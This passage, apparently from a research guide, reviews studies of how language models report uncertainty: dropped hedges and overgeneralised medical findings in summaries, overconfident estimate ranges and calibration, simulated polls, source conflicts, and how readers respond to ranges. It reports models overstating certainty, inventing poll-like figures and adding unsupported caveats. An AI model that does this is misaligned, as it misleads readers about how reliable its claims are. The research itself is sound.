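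Du and colleagues also tested whether a model that drops hedges can recognise them, and found that it usually can. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and asked it for the uncertainty level of a named finding. It was right 78% of the time, although it often confused "probable" with "possible". In its plain summaries, the same model had kept the right level for only 46% of the findings it retained, and for 63% when told to preserve hedges. The instruction therefore closed about half of the gap between recognising hedges and keeping them, though this is approximate because the two tests used different mixes of findings.

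### Findings that outgrow the study

A summary can also overstate a result without touching a hedge, by applying it to more people than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it

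- dropped the quantity or the particular group, as in "parental warmth is protective",
- reported the result in the present tense, or
- recommended an action.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a conclusion like this. The table shows how many of their summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
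|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

According to one abstract, a weekly injection of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Its version left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the abstract.

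For the full articles, the researchers compared three of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The experts generalised about as often as the articles did, but the models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts'. Other human writers would probably generalise more often than these experts, since a university press office, for example, has more reason to exaggerate than a doctor writing for doctors.

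The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which an assistant shouldn't copy. Odds are the share that did something divided by the share that didn't, and they grow much faster than the share itself. The paper similarly describes Llama 3.3 as "39 times" as likely to generalise as the original abstracts, but on the medical abstracts the shares were 89% for Llama 3.3 and 20% for the originals, a ratio of about four and a half.

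Not every generalisation is a mistake. The present tense is often reasonable for a well-established effect, and Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. Polls are meant to generalise from a sample to a population, so "Americans" is fair where "patients" might not be. The tense matters more with polls, because an assistant that writes in December that 52% of Americans "want" the federal government to lead on AI is describing interviews from February and March.

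### Asking the model to be careful

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, the instruction multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 3.3. They suggest it may work like telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant. Another explanation seems at least as likely, which is that asking for accuracy doesn't specify scope, and "the drug is effective" contains no wrong fact.

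Instructions that explicitly mention uncertainty work better than general ones. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another. The first two, to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, reduced the number of changes in certainty, but most of the remaining changes still made the text more certain. Adding "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" made upward and downward changes about equally common. With all three instructions, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 64% to 42% in news rewriting and from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing. The last instruction therefore removed most of the bias but left many individual errors, which don't cancel out for a reader who sees only one answer.

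The evidence conflicts on whether models preserve caveats better when their "temperature" is set to zero, which makes their output less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at that setting and recommend it, but in the rewriting tests by Belem and colleagues it increased changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. The two teams used different models and measures, so there is no good basis yet for a general rule.

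### Newer models and added caveats

Developers have since replaced all ten models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, including those that were new when tested in March 2025. The three models in the clinical study date from 2025. Belem and colleagues used small or open models for most of their work, but they also gave the news task to some larger models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the much smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

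More recent GPT models add more caveats that the source doesn't support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. It counted the caveats that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" the authors' conclusion. In paragraphs analysing results, the original text had 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra's revisions had 1.30, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 0.1. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 8% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did.

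The number of caveats the models added depended on the prompt. No model added any when the prompt asked only for polishing. When it asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did with the peer-review prompt. Two PhD students checked some of the results against the full papers. Most of the changes to the authors' claims were fair corrections, but both students found 36 of 60 added caveats redundant and only 16 warranted.

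The newest models may still drop hedges, because Liao and colleagues measured only added caveats and weakened claims. A model could easily leave out the source's own caveat and add a vaguer one. If a user asked it to check the 52%, a warning that one poll can't establish what Americans think would be longer and less informative than "±3.5 points".

### Why models do this

Hedges take up words, so a model that is shortening a text may cut them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But several models also raised the certainty in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. The study found no meaningful relationship between a model's confidence in a claim and whether it strengthened that claim.

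Another possible cause is training on human preferences, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers. Earlier work on question answering supports this, but nobody has shown that this preference causes models to drop hedges when rewriting. Other raters may favour caveats. When Liao and colleagues had two AI models review the rewritten paragraphs, removing only the added caveats lowered the overall score by 0.8 points out of 10. A developer who trained on scores like these could end up with a model that hedges too much.

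Models also seem to treat the evidence behind a conclusion as a minor detail. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what models put in their summaries with what people wanted there. For reports of randomised trials, people rated the importance of the comparison between treated and untreated groups at 5.0 out of 5, and that of the study's implications at 2.0. In the models' summaries, the comparison scored 3.2 and the implications 4.6. When asked directly, however, the models rated the comparison 4.6 and the implications 3.6. Like Gemini with the hedges, these older models were better at identifying what mattered than at prioritising it in their writing.

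Finally, models may drop caveats because they favor sweeping statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, which the human participants clearly didn't. Newspaper style may also contribute, since in the news task Claude and Gemini used phrases like "scientists have discovered", which are hard to combine with a "may".

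### What happens to the numbers

These experiments mainly test verbal hedges, and none measures how often models drop a margin of error, range or sample size. A search found no experiment dedicated to this, but it wasn't exhaustive. The gap is serious for polls, where most of the stated uncertainty is numerical.

A rewrite can drop all of its source's figures and still score almost the same as the source on a test of hedges. In one source sentence from the study by Belem and colleagues, bleeding had made 242 patients (4.7%) stop taking one blood thinner, compared with 95 (1.7%) on another treatment. The rewrite replaced these figures with "significantly more patients", so a reader couldn't tell whether the difference was 3 percentage points or 30. The judge rated the rewrite only very slightly less certain than the source.

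An invented trial shows how this can happen in stages.

| Version | Sentence | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Source | In a trial of 240 adults over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). | Nothing |
| First rewrite | In a trial of 240 adults over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points on average. | The range |
| Second rewrite | In adults over 65, the drug significantly lowered blood pressure. | The estimate and the sample size |
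| Third rewrite | The drug lowers blood pressure. | The population |

The first rewrite omits that the true effect could be as small as 1 point, which would hardly be worth a daily pill. "Significantly" in the second means only that the range excludes zero, but many readers will take it to mean "a lot". After the third, a 40-year-old would reasonably think the result applied to them. The source has no "may" or "suggests" to drop, so counting lost hedges would reveal no problem at any stage. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would catch only the last step. One short sentence can keep all three parts: "In adults over 65 it lowered blood pressure by about 6 points, though the true average could be anywhere from 1 to 11."

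A rewrite can also keep a figure but change its meaning. In another of the science sentences, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to break at least one rule of an advertising code. Claude Haiku wrote that three-quarters had "identified" the advertisements as breaking the code, which presents the participants' opinion as fact. Assistants could easily make the same mistake when reporting a poll.

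*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) comes closest to testing how models report statistics. In it, three models summarised 200 clinical trials in 150 to 200 words each. One person scored 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful to the trial record. The average was 2.73 for statistical claims, including significance and confidence intervals, and 2.29 for numerical results such as percentages and effect sizes. The models seem to have had more trouble with numerical results than with statistical claims. But the sample is small, and a score for conveying intervals correctly doesn't show how often summaries left them out.

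Missing figures should be easier to catch than missing hedges, because a simple program can check whether "±3.5" and "1,330" appear in a reply, while people disagree about whether "suggests" is weaker than "indicates". Belem and colleagues propose comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the level of certainty. For a poll, an assistant could list the estimate, margin of error, population and dates before writing, then check its draft against the list. This is a more definite task than "be accurate", though nobody seems to have tested how well it works.

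## Estimation tests: how well language models judge their own numbers

An assistant can copy a margin of error only when the source prints one. Many sources don't, and an assistant that answers from memory has no source. It can still write "somewhere between 40% and 60%" or "I'm 90% sure", but the range or confidence level comes from the model. Researchers have tested such estimates on questions with known answers. Models usually give ranges that are too narrow, and they state too much confidence on hard questions and sometimes too little on easy ones. Newer models do better, but even the best one in a spring 2026 test gave 90% ranges that contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

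### Asking for 99% and getting 65%

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) or how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (about 10¹¹). The models had to give a range, with a lower and an upper power of ten, at a stated confidence level. The researchers measured coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, on 500 questions.

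The main models were small and cheap: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, their 99% ranges contained the true value 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

Coverage alone is a poor target, since a range of 0% to 100% covers every possible poll result. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler score, which charges a range for its width and for missing:

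score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is one minus the stated confidence. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point by which the range misses the truth adds 20 to the score. If the truth is 70, a 90% range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220, while a range of 30 to 80 scores only its width, 50. If the truth is 55, both ranges contain it, so the narrow one scores 20 and the wide one 50.

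The factor 2/α means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the range it actually believes. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the score for width, and it removes 2/α points of penalty whenever the truth lies further up. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of the truth lying above the range is more than α/2. The best 90% range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side and a 90% chance that the truth lies inside.

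FermiEval adds a penalty of 200 to the score of a 99% range for each power of ten by which the range misses the answer. GPT-4o mini's average score was about 238. Only 36% of its ranges missed, so those misses must have averaged roughly three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few enormous misses probably account for much of that average, but the ranges were clearly more than a little too narrow.

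Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel," in which a model draws on only a random slice of its own uncertainty each time it answers and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a range that covers the whole slice can't contain the truth more than 65% of the time, which would explain why coverage stayed flat. The theory also suggests a way to get a 90% range, which is to ask the same question many times and combine the 5th percentile of the lower ends with the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The researchers prove that this works if the theory is right, but they don't test it in their experiments.

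They also tried measuring uncertainty directly from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini can output for each possible first number. At the 99% level, ranges built from those probabilities contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the ranges the model wrote, so the probabilities reflected uncertainty that the written answers left out. At the 90% level, these ranges scored worse than the written ones because their extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. The test may be somewhat harsh, since it limited replies to 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words, which leaves little room to reason.

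### Correcting the ranges afterwards

A developer who knows that a model's ranges are too narrow can widen them by a measured amount using conformal prediction, which treats the model as a black box.

1. Collect n questions with known answers and have the model give a range for each.
2. For each question, compute s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true answer. For the range 40 to 60 and a truth of 70, s is 10, the size of the miss. For 30 to 80 it is −10, because the range had 10 points to spare.
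3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For every new question, subtract q from the lower end of the model's range and add q to the upper end.

FermiEval has a separate set of 500 questions for calculating q, the amount added to each side of a new range. The misses on these questions are sorted by size, and at the 99% level q is the 496th value, which is the fifth-largest. If q were 12 points, a new range of 40 to 60 would become 28 to 72. The method works because the miss on a new question of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so at most 1% of new questions will have a miss larger than q.

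After the correction, coverage was close to the stated level for all the models. Epstein and colleagues report a 54% improvement in the Winkler score, but most of it comes from the 99% ranges, where each miss adds a large penalty. The score fell by about 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

The correction needs at least 19 questions with known answers for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range, and in practice several hundred. The new questions must also resemble the old ones, which is a harder requirement to meet. A developer who calibrated a model on questions about ants and pennies would have no guarantee for drug trials, and an assistant gets questions on all kinds of subjects. The guarantee also holds only on average. The correction widens every range by the same amount, so ranges can be needlessly wide for easy questions and still too narrow for hard ones. For public opinion,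 the "known answers" would themselves be polls, with their own errors.

### Estimating real statistics

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on statistics closer to what users want than a count of pennies. It uses 178 averages from data on American health, pay and company finance. Most are for randomly chosen groups, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few such numbers have been published, so a model has to work them out from related knowledge. Each model gave its estimates as probability distributions.

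The estimates were about as accurate as a random sample of five. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true health figures than the average of five people 74% of the time, but closer than the average of 30 people only 38% of the time. On pay, it beat a sample of five job postings 37% of the time and a sample of 30 postings 9% of the time. On company finance, it was closer about half the time whatever the sample size, probably because funding is so uneven that one giant deal can skew even a sample of 30.

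A model's estimate of public opinion on a question that no pollster has asked can be expected to be roughly as accurate as a poll of five people, which has a margin of error of ±44 points. Models can do much better on opinions that newspapers report every week.

The models' own uncertainty was an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Wider distributions tended to go with larger errors in the health data, but often didn't in pay and finance. Even the best models were overconfident on finance, where a range had to extend about three of their standard deviations either side of the estimate to include 80% of the true values. With well-calibrated normal distributions, 1.3 would be enough. On pay, the models were underconfident. Renda and colleagues varied the system prompt, the temperature and the way of asking for the distribution, but none of these changes made much difference.

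*QuantSightBench* (2026) tested numerical forecasts by models that could search for information first. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly gave better ranges than their predecessors, but no model's 90% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. The rate was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from ranges that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) had AI agents estimate causal effects from datasets and give 95% ranges. Of the ranges that missed, 72% had their centre about right but were too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range with the coverage seen in *QuantSightBench* would have to be 30% to 40% wider to contain the true value 90% of the time. That is a usable rule of thumb for similar forecasts from similar models, but it would have failed badly on FermiEval, where the misses were far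 larger than a bell curve would predict.

### Confidence in a single answer

An assistant can also give one figure and state how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reports on 11 models and six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones.

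The researchers created LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance for every guess. For the one-year range, the models stated a chance of 34.2% on average, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%.

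As with people, the models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the extreme case. Its stated confidence hardly changed, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, judged their chances far better. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their real chance of being right averaged 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. The other models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, so a stated "85%" is often just a round number.

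Calibration error is a common summary measure. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is right 76% of the time and always states 76% confidence has zero calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't help anybody tell a right answer from a wrong one. The Brier score is better at detecting this problem. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The table gives results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026). The last column shows what each model would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy.

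| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models clearly beat the constant baseline, so their confidence is informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 55% every time. Recent models therefore differ from each other more than general statements about "AI overconfidence" suggest. A human tester still had the lowest calibration error.

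Even the most capable models can misjudge how likely they are to be right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of research agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence on the easier version of the task. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 83% were right. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers were given with at least 80% confidence. On 300 questions in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a much smaller open model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

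Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model estimated its chance of settling each one at 62% on average and settled nine (10%). Settling nine open problems is remarkable, but anyone relying on the model's estimates would have expected about 54.

Training causes part of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training made the models more accurate but raised their calibration error by 13 points on average. The researchers also showed each trained model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's. Stated confidence was 18 percentage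 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A developer can therefore present an assistant's figure back to it as a user's suggestion and ask how likely the figure is to be right. In the study, this reduced overconfidence without retraining, but much of it remained.

### Whether "probably" means anything

Assistants hedge more often in words than in percentages. A hedge would be useful even if a model gave it an unusual meaning, as long as that meaning stayed the same. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently. They had each model answer the same question several times and measured how often the other answers contradicted the first. More contradictions meant lower internal confidence. For each hedge, they then averaged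 this measure over all the sentences containing it.

A model's choice of hedge was a poor guide to its internal confidence, though whether it hedged at all was somewhat informative. Within one set of questions, the average internal confidence behind different hedges varied little, so "probably" and "possibly" indicated nearly the same confidence. The meaning of hedges also changed between tasks. On the kind of questions used to measure them, GPT-5's hedges predicted its internal confidence to within 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on other kinds the error was 0.26. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

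Training can improve this considerably. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how well the answers agreed. They inserted a matching hedge into each answer ("possible" for 40% to 55% agreement, "likely" for 55% to 70%, "very likely" for 80% to 90%) and trained the model on the result. They then scored how closely the model's hedges matched its internal confidence, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Three small open models started at 0.52 or 0.53. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised the score to at most 0.59, and training raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. After training, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points for the model they tested on more datasets.

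A hedge can accurately reflect a model's uncertainty and still be wrong. If a model learned the withdrawn 12% figure for churchgoing from hundreds of news stories, it will give 12% every time, and this training would teach it to add "certain". The method shows how uncertain the model is about its answer, but it doesn't detect or correct errors that all its samples share.

Models are worst at expressing the kind of uncertainty that matters most for a poll, which is how uncertain the estimate itself is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored models on putting risks into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on describing how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 on describing how uncertain that likelihood was. An assistant may therefore reasonably describe 52% as "about half" but fail to convey whether the figure rests on a thousand interviews or on ten.

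### Simulated polls

When no poll exists, an assistant can simulate the respondents. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) tested this for Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the result. He gave a model the age, sex, race, education, income, state and politics of each of 1,500 American adults from a June 2025 survey, and had it answer the survey's questions as that person. The average error per answer option on Donald Trump's approval rating ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on which OpenAI model he used.

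The best model, GPT-4o mini, estimated Trump's approval at 39%, compared with 42% in the real survey. Its estimates for groups of respondents were much worse, with an average error of 8 points. For example, it estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, when 70% did. On a less familiar subject, it reversed the result.

| Should cities lose some power over zoning, so that developers can build more homes? | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
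|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

Even among real people with an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the simulated figure.

Some of this comes from the instructions, which asked for the answer each person was most likely to give. "Don't know" is hardly ever the most likely answer, even in a group where a quarter of the people would choose it. The same rule exaggerates majorities. If 70% of a group disapproves, the most likely answer for nearly every member is "disapprove". Asking for probabilities would be fairer. More information and a newer model didn't reliably help, and nobody could have known in advance which of the new results to trust. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switched to GPT-5, asked for step-by-step reasoning and added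 each person's voting history and view on tariffs. The set-up that did best on voting intentions for Congress, coming within one point, did worst on Trump's approval. On immigration, the error with all the extra information was 11.3 points.

Asking a model for the percentages directly avoids the problem with the most likely answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with predictions that researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 campaign. All nine sets of predictions for Kamala Harris were too favourable. The median was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo went above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Web access didn't fix the bias, and several models gave the same answer for days. The models had to predict an exit poll of voters, while three of the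 five polls sampled all adults, but that difference can't explain a figure above 80%. The models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

An assistant should never present a recalled or simulated percentage as a poll result. Anyone who reads "59% of Americans want to limit zoning rules" will assume that somebody asked Americans. If nobody did, the sentence is as false as one of Wedgewood's polls, even if the simulation is good and the assistant meant no harm. Readers also can't check the number, because it has no survey dates, question or sponsor. Worse, it is easy to add a margin of error, since the usual formula gives ±2.5 points for 1,500 respondents whether or not they exist. If a user pastes the sentence into an article, another assistant could then cite that article as a source.

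A recalled figure is different because it may come from a real poll. But it may be several years old, or a blend of polls with different wording, and the model usually can't tell. It should search for the poll and, if the search fails, say that the figure is from memory.

### When memory and the source disagree

Searching creates a new problem when the page a model finds contradicts what it learned in training. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built a test that keeps the question the same and changes only the supplied information, which can be right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. A system gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining to answer. Pham and Tran then scaled the total to 100.

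Most systems follow a fixed rule. With a Qwen model, those that trusted the supplied information scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Those that relied on memory avoided most of the second loss but gave up much of the first gain. The score of any fixed rule is a weighted average of its two results:

score = π × (score on right sources) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong sources)

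where π is the share of sources that are right. A rule that scores 68 on right sources and −65 on wrong ones gets about 55 if 90% of the sources are right, and about 2 if half are. No fixed rule is therefore best everywhere, and the choice depends on how reliable the sources are.

Pham and Tran show that a large disagreement between a model and a source doesn't indicate which one is wrong. When the source was wrong, the average disagreement was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a source more weight the further the source moves the model from its original answer. On questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 70% of the wrong sources, compared with 20% for a plain reader, which more often declined to answer.

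Their own system writes notes on the model's knowledge, with a confidence for each item, and then produces an answer that states both sides. A separate step picks one side, using an estimate of π that the user can set. On questions that Qwen could answer by itself, when the source was wrong, plain reading gave the right answer in only 8% of cases, compared with 67% with the notes. But on questions about housing law, where the model had little knowledge, the system did worse than plain reading (2.0 against 11.4).

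For polls, π depends mostly on the kind of page. A pollster's own topline almost always prints the pollster's figure correctly, and opinion changes, so the assistant should trust a topline of 52% over a remembered 60%. It should still check the page again, because it may have opened an old edition or read the row for Democrats. A forum post or an unknown aggregator deserves much less trust. In either case, the assistant shouldn't average the two figures, because no pollster found 56%. If it can't settle the matter, it can state both: "This page gives 52%, but I recall a figure near 60% from an earlier survey and couldn't find out why they differ."

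### Ranges an assistant can offer as its own

An assistant can justify ranges that it calculates from published figures, because readers can repeat the calculation. For example, if a survey's headline result has no margin of error, the assistant can calculate a minimum margin from the size of a random sample. It can also base a range on the past errors of similar estimates, such as late election polls.

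A range that comes only from the model's judgement needs more caution. It can be useful for a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in a city, where a rough idea is better than none. The assistant shouldn't attach a confidence level such as 95% to it unless the developer has measured the model's coverage on similar questions, and it should make the range wider than its first attempt. For public opinion, if no poll exists, words are safer than a range in percentages, which looks too much like a margin of error.

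| Where the range comes from | A suitable label |
|---|---|
| The pollster | "±3.5 points, according to the pollster" |
| A calculation | "at least ±3 points, by my calculation from the sample size" |
| Past errors | "late polls have missed the lead by 3 to 5 points on average" |
| The model's judgement, about a quantity | "my own rough guess, not from a source, is 50 to 400" |
| The model's judgement, about opinion | "I found no poll on this, and I'd only be guessing at what people think" |

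A label such as "my own rough guess" belongs in the same sentence as a number such as "50 to 400", because people who copy the sentence will probably copy the label too. They won't copy a general notice at the bottom of the screen that the assistant can make mistakes.

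## Reader experiments: how people respond to ranges, words and probabilities

A clearly labelled range is useful only if readers notice and understand it. In experiments, numerical ranges reduce trust in a figure only slightly, although many scientists and journalists leave uncertainty out because they expect people to stop trusting any figure that comes with a caveat. A sentence that warns of uncertainty without giving its size reduces trust more, and readers barely notice words such as "about". There are fewer experiments on users of AI answers, and their results are less clear.

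### Ranges beside a figure

The most thorough evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with about 5,800 people. Participants read a short text containing an official figure, and the researchers varied how the text expressed the figure's uncertainty.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the figure. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average ratings on seven-point scales,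 across all three topics.

| Rating | Figure alone | With the range | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Psychologists usually express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. The sentence lowered trust in the figure by d = 0.75. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 70% chance that a random person who saw the figure alone would trust it more than a random person who read the sentence, where 50% would mean no effect. For the range, d was 0.17, which corresponds to 55% and wasn't statistically significant.

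The second experiment varied the size of the uncertainty. Some ranges were half as wide as the original and others twice as wide, and the worded version said the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. These changes made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was. Readers noticed the range but apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide or narrow, since they had nothing to compare it with. Poll readers probably have the same problem. Few will know that ±3.5 points is ordinary for a national sample, so it helps to explain what the range means for the claim, for example that the true share may be just under half.

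The third experiment compared eight versions of a news article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. The true fall could have been anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000. Putting this range in brackets after the figure didn't significantly lower trust in the figure. Trust fell by about d = 0.35 when the article gave the range without the central figure, and also when it wrote the range as "±99,000". In the fourth experiment, on net migration from the European Union, neither a range nor "±33,000" significantly lowered trust, but an explicit sentence about the uncertainty lowered it again (d = 0.42).

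Only one experiment therefore counts against the plus-or-minus sign, and in that experiment the uncertainty was nearly as large as the figure. But the bracketed range did at least as well in both experiments, and it saves readers from working out the limits themselves. An assistant loses nothing by writing "52% (48.5% to 55.5%, from sampling error alone)" instead of "52% ± 3.5".

People who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" judged the figure to be no more uncertain than people who read the number alone did. This is a problem for AI assistants because "about", the easiest hedge to write, is ambiguous and will probably convey no doubt at all.

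The migration experiment also tested whether people use uncertainty to dismiss figures they dislike. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less in every version, but the caveats affected them no differently from anyone else. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by d = 0.15 and trust in its source by d = 0.03. The explicit sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by d = 0.55 and trust in its source by d = 0.21.

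The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. The second version called the new rate "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers were volunteers who already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7, so more suspicious readers might react differently.

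The BBC range did no harm, and it was useful. Because it included the old rate of 3.8%, an attentive reader could see that the unexpected rise might be noise.

The explicit sentence used words instead of numbers, but it also left out the size of the uncertainty, so the results don't show that numbers work better than words. Readers had to imagine the size, and they seem to have imagined more uncertainty than there was. (The unemployment range went only about 5% either side of the figure.) A sentence that gives the size in words might do as well as a range. Lower trust is harmful when it falls further than the evidence justifies, but as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, somebody who had thought the figure was exact is right to trust it a little less after seeing the range.

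### Replications and contrary results

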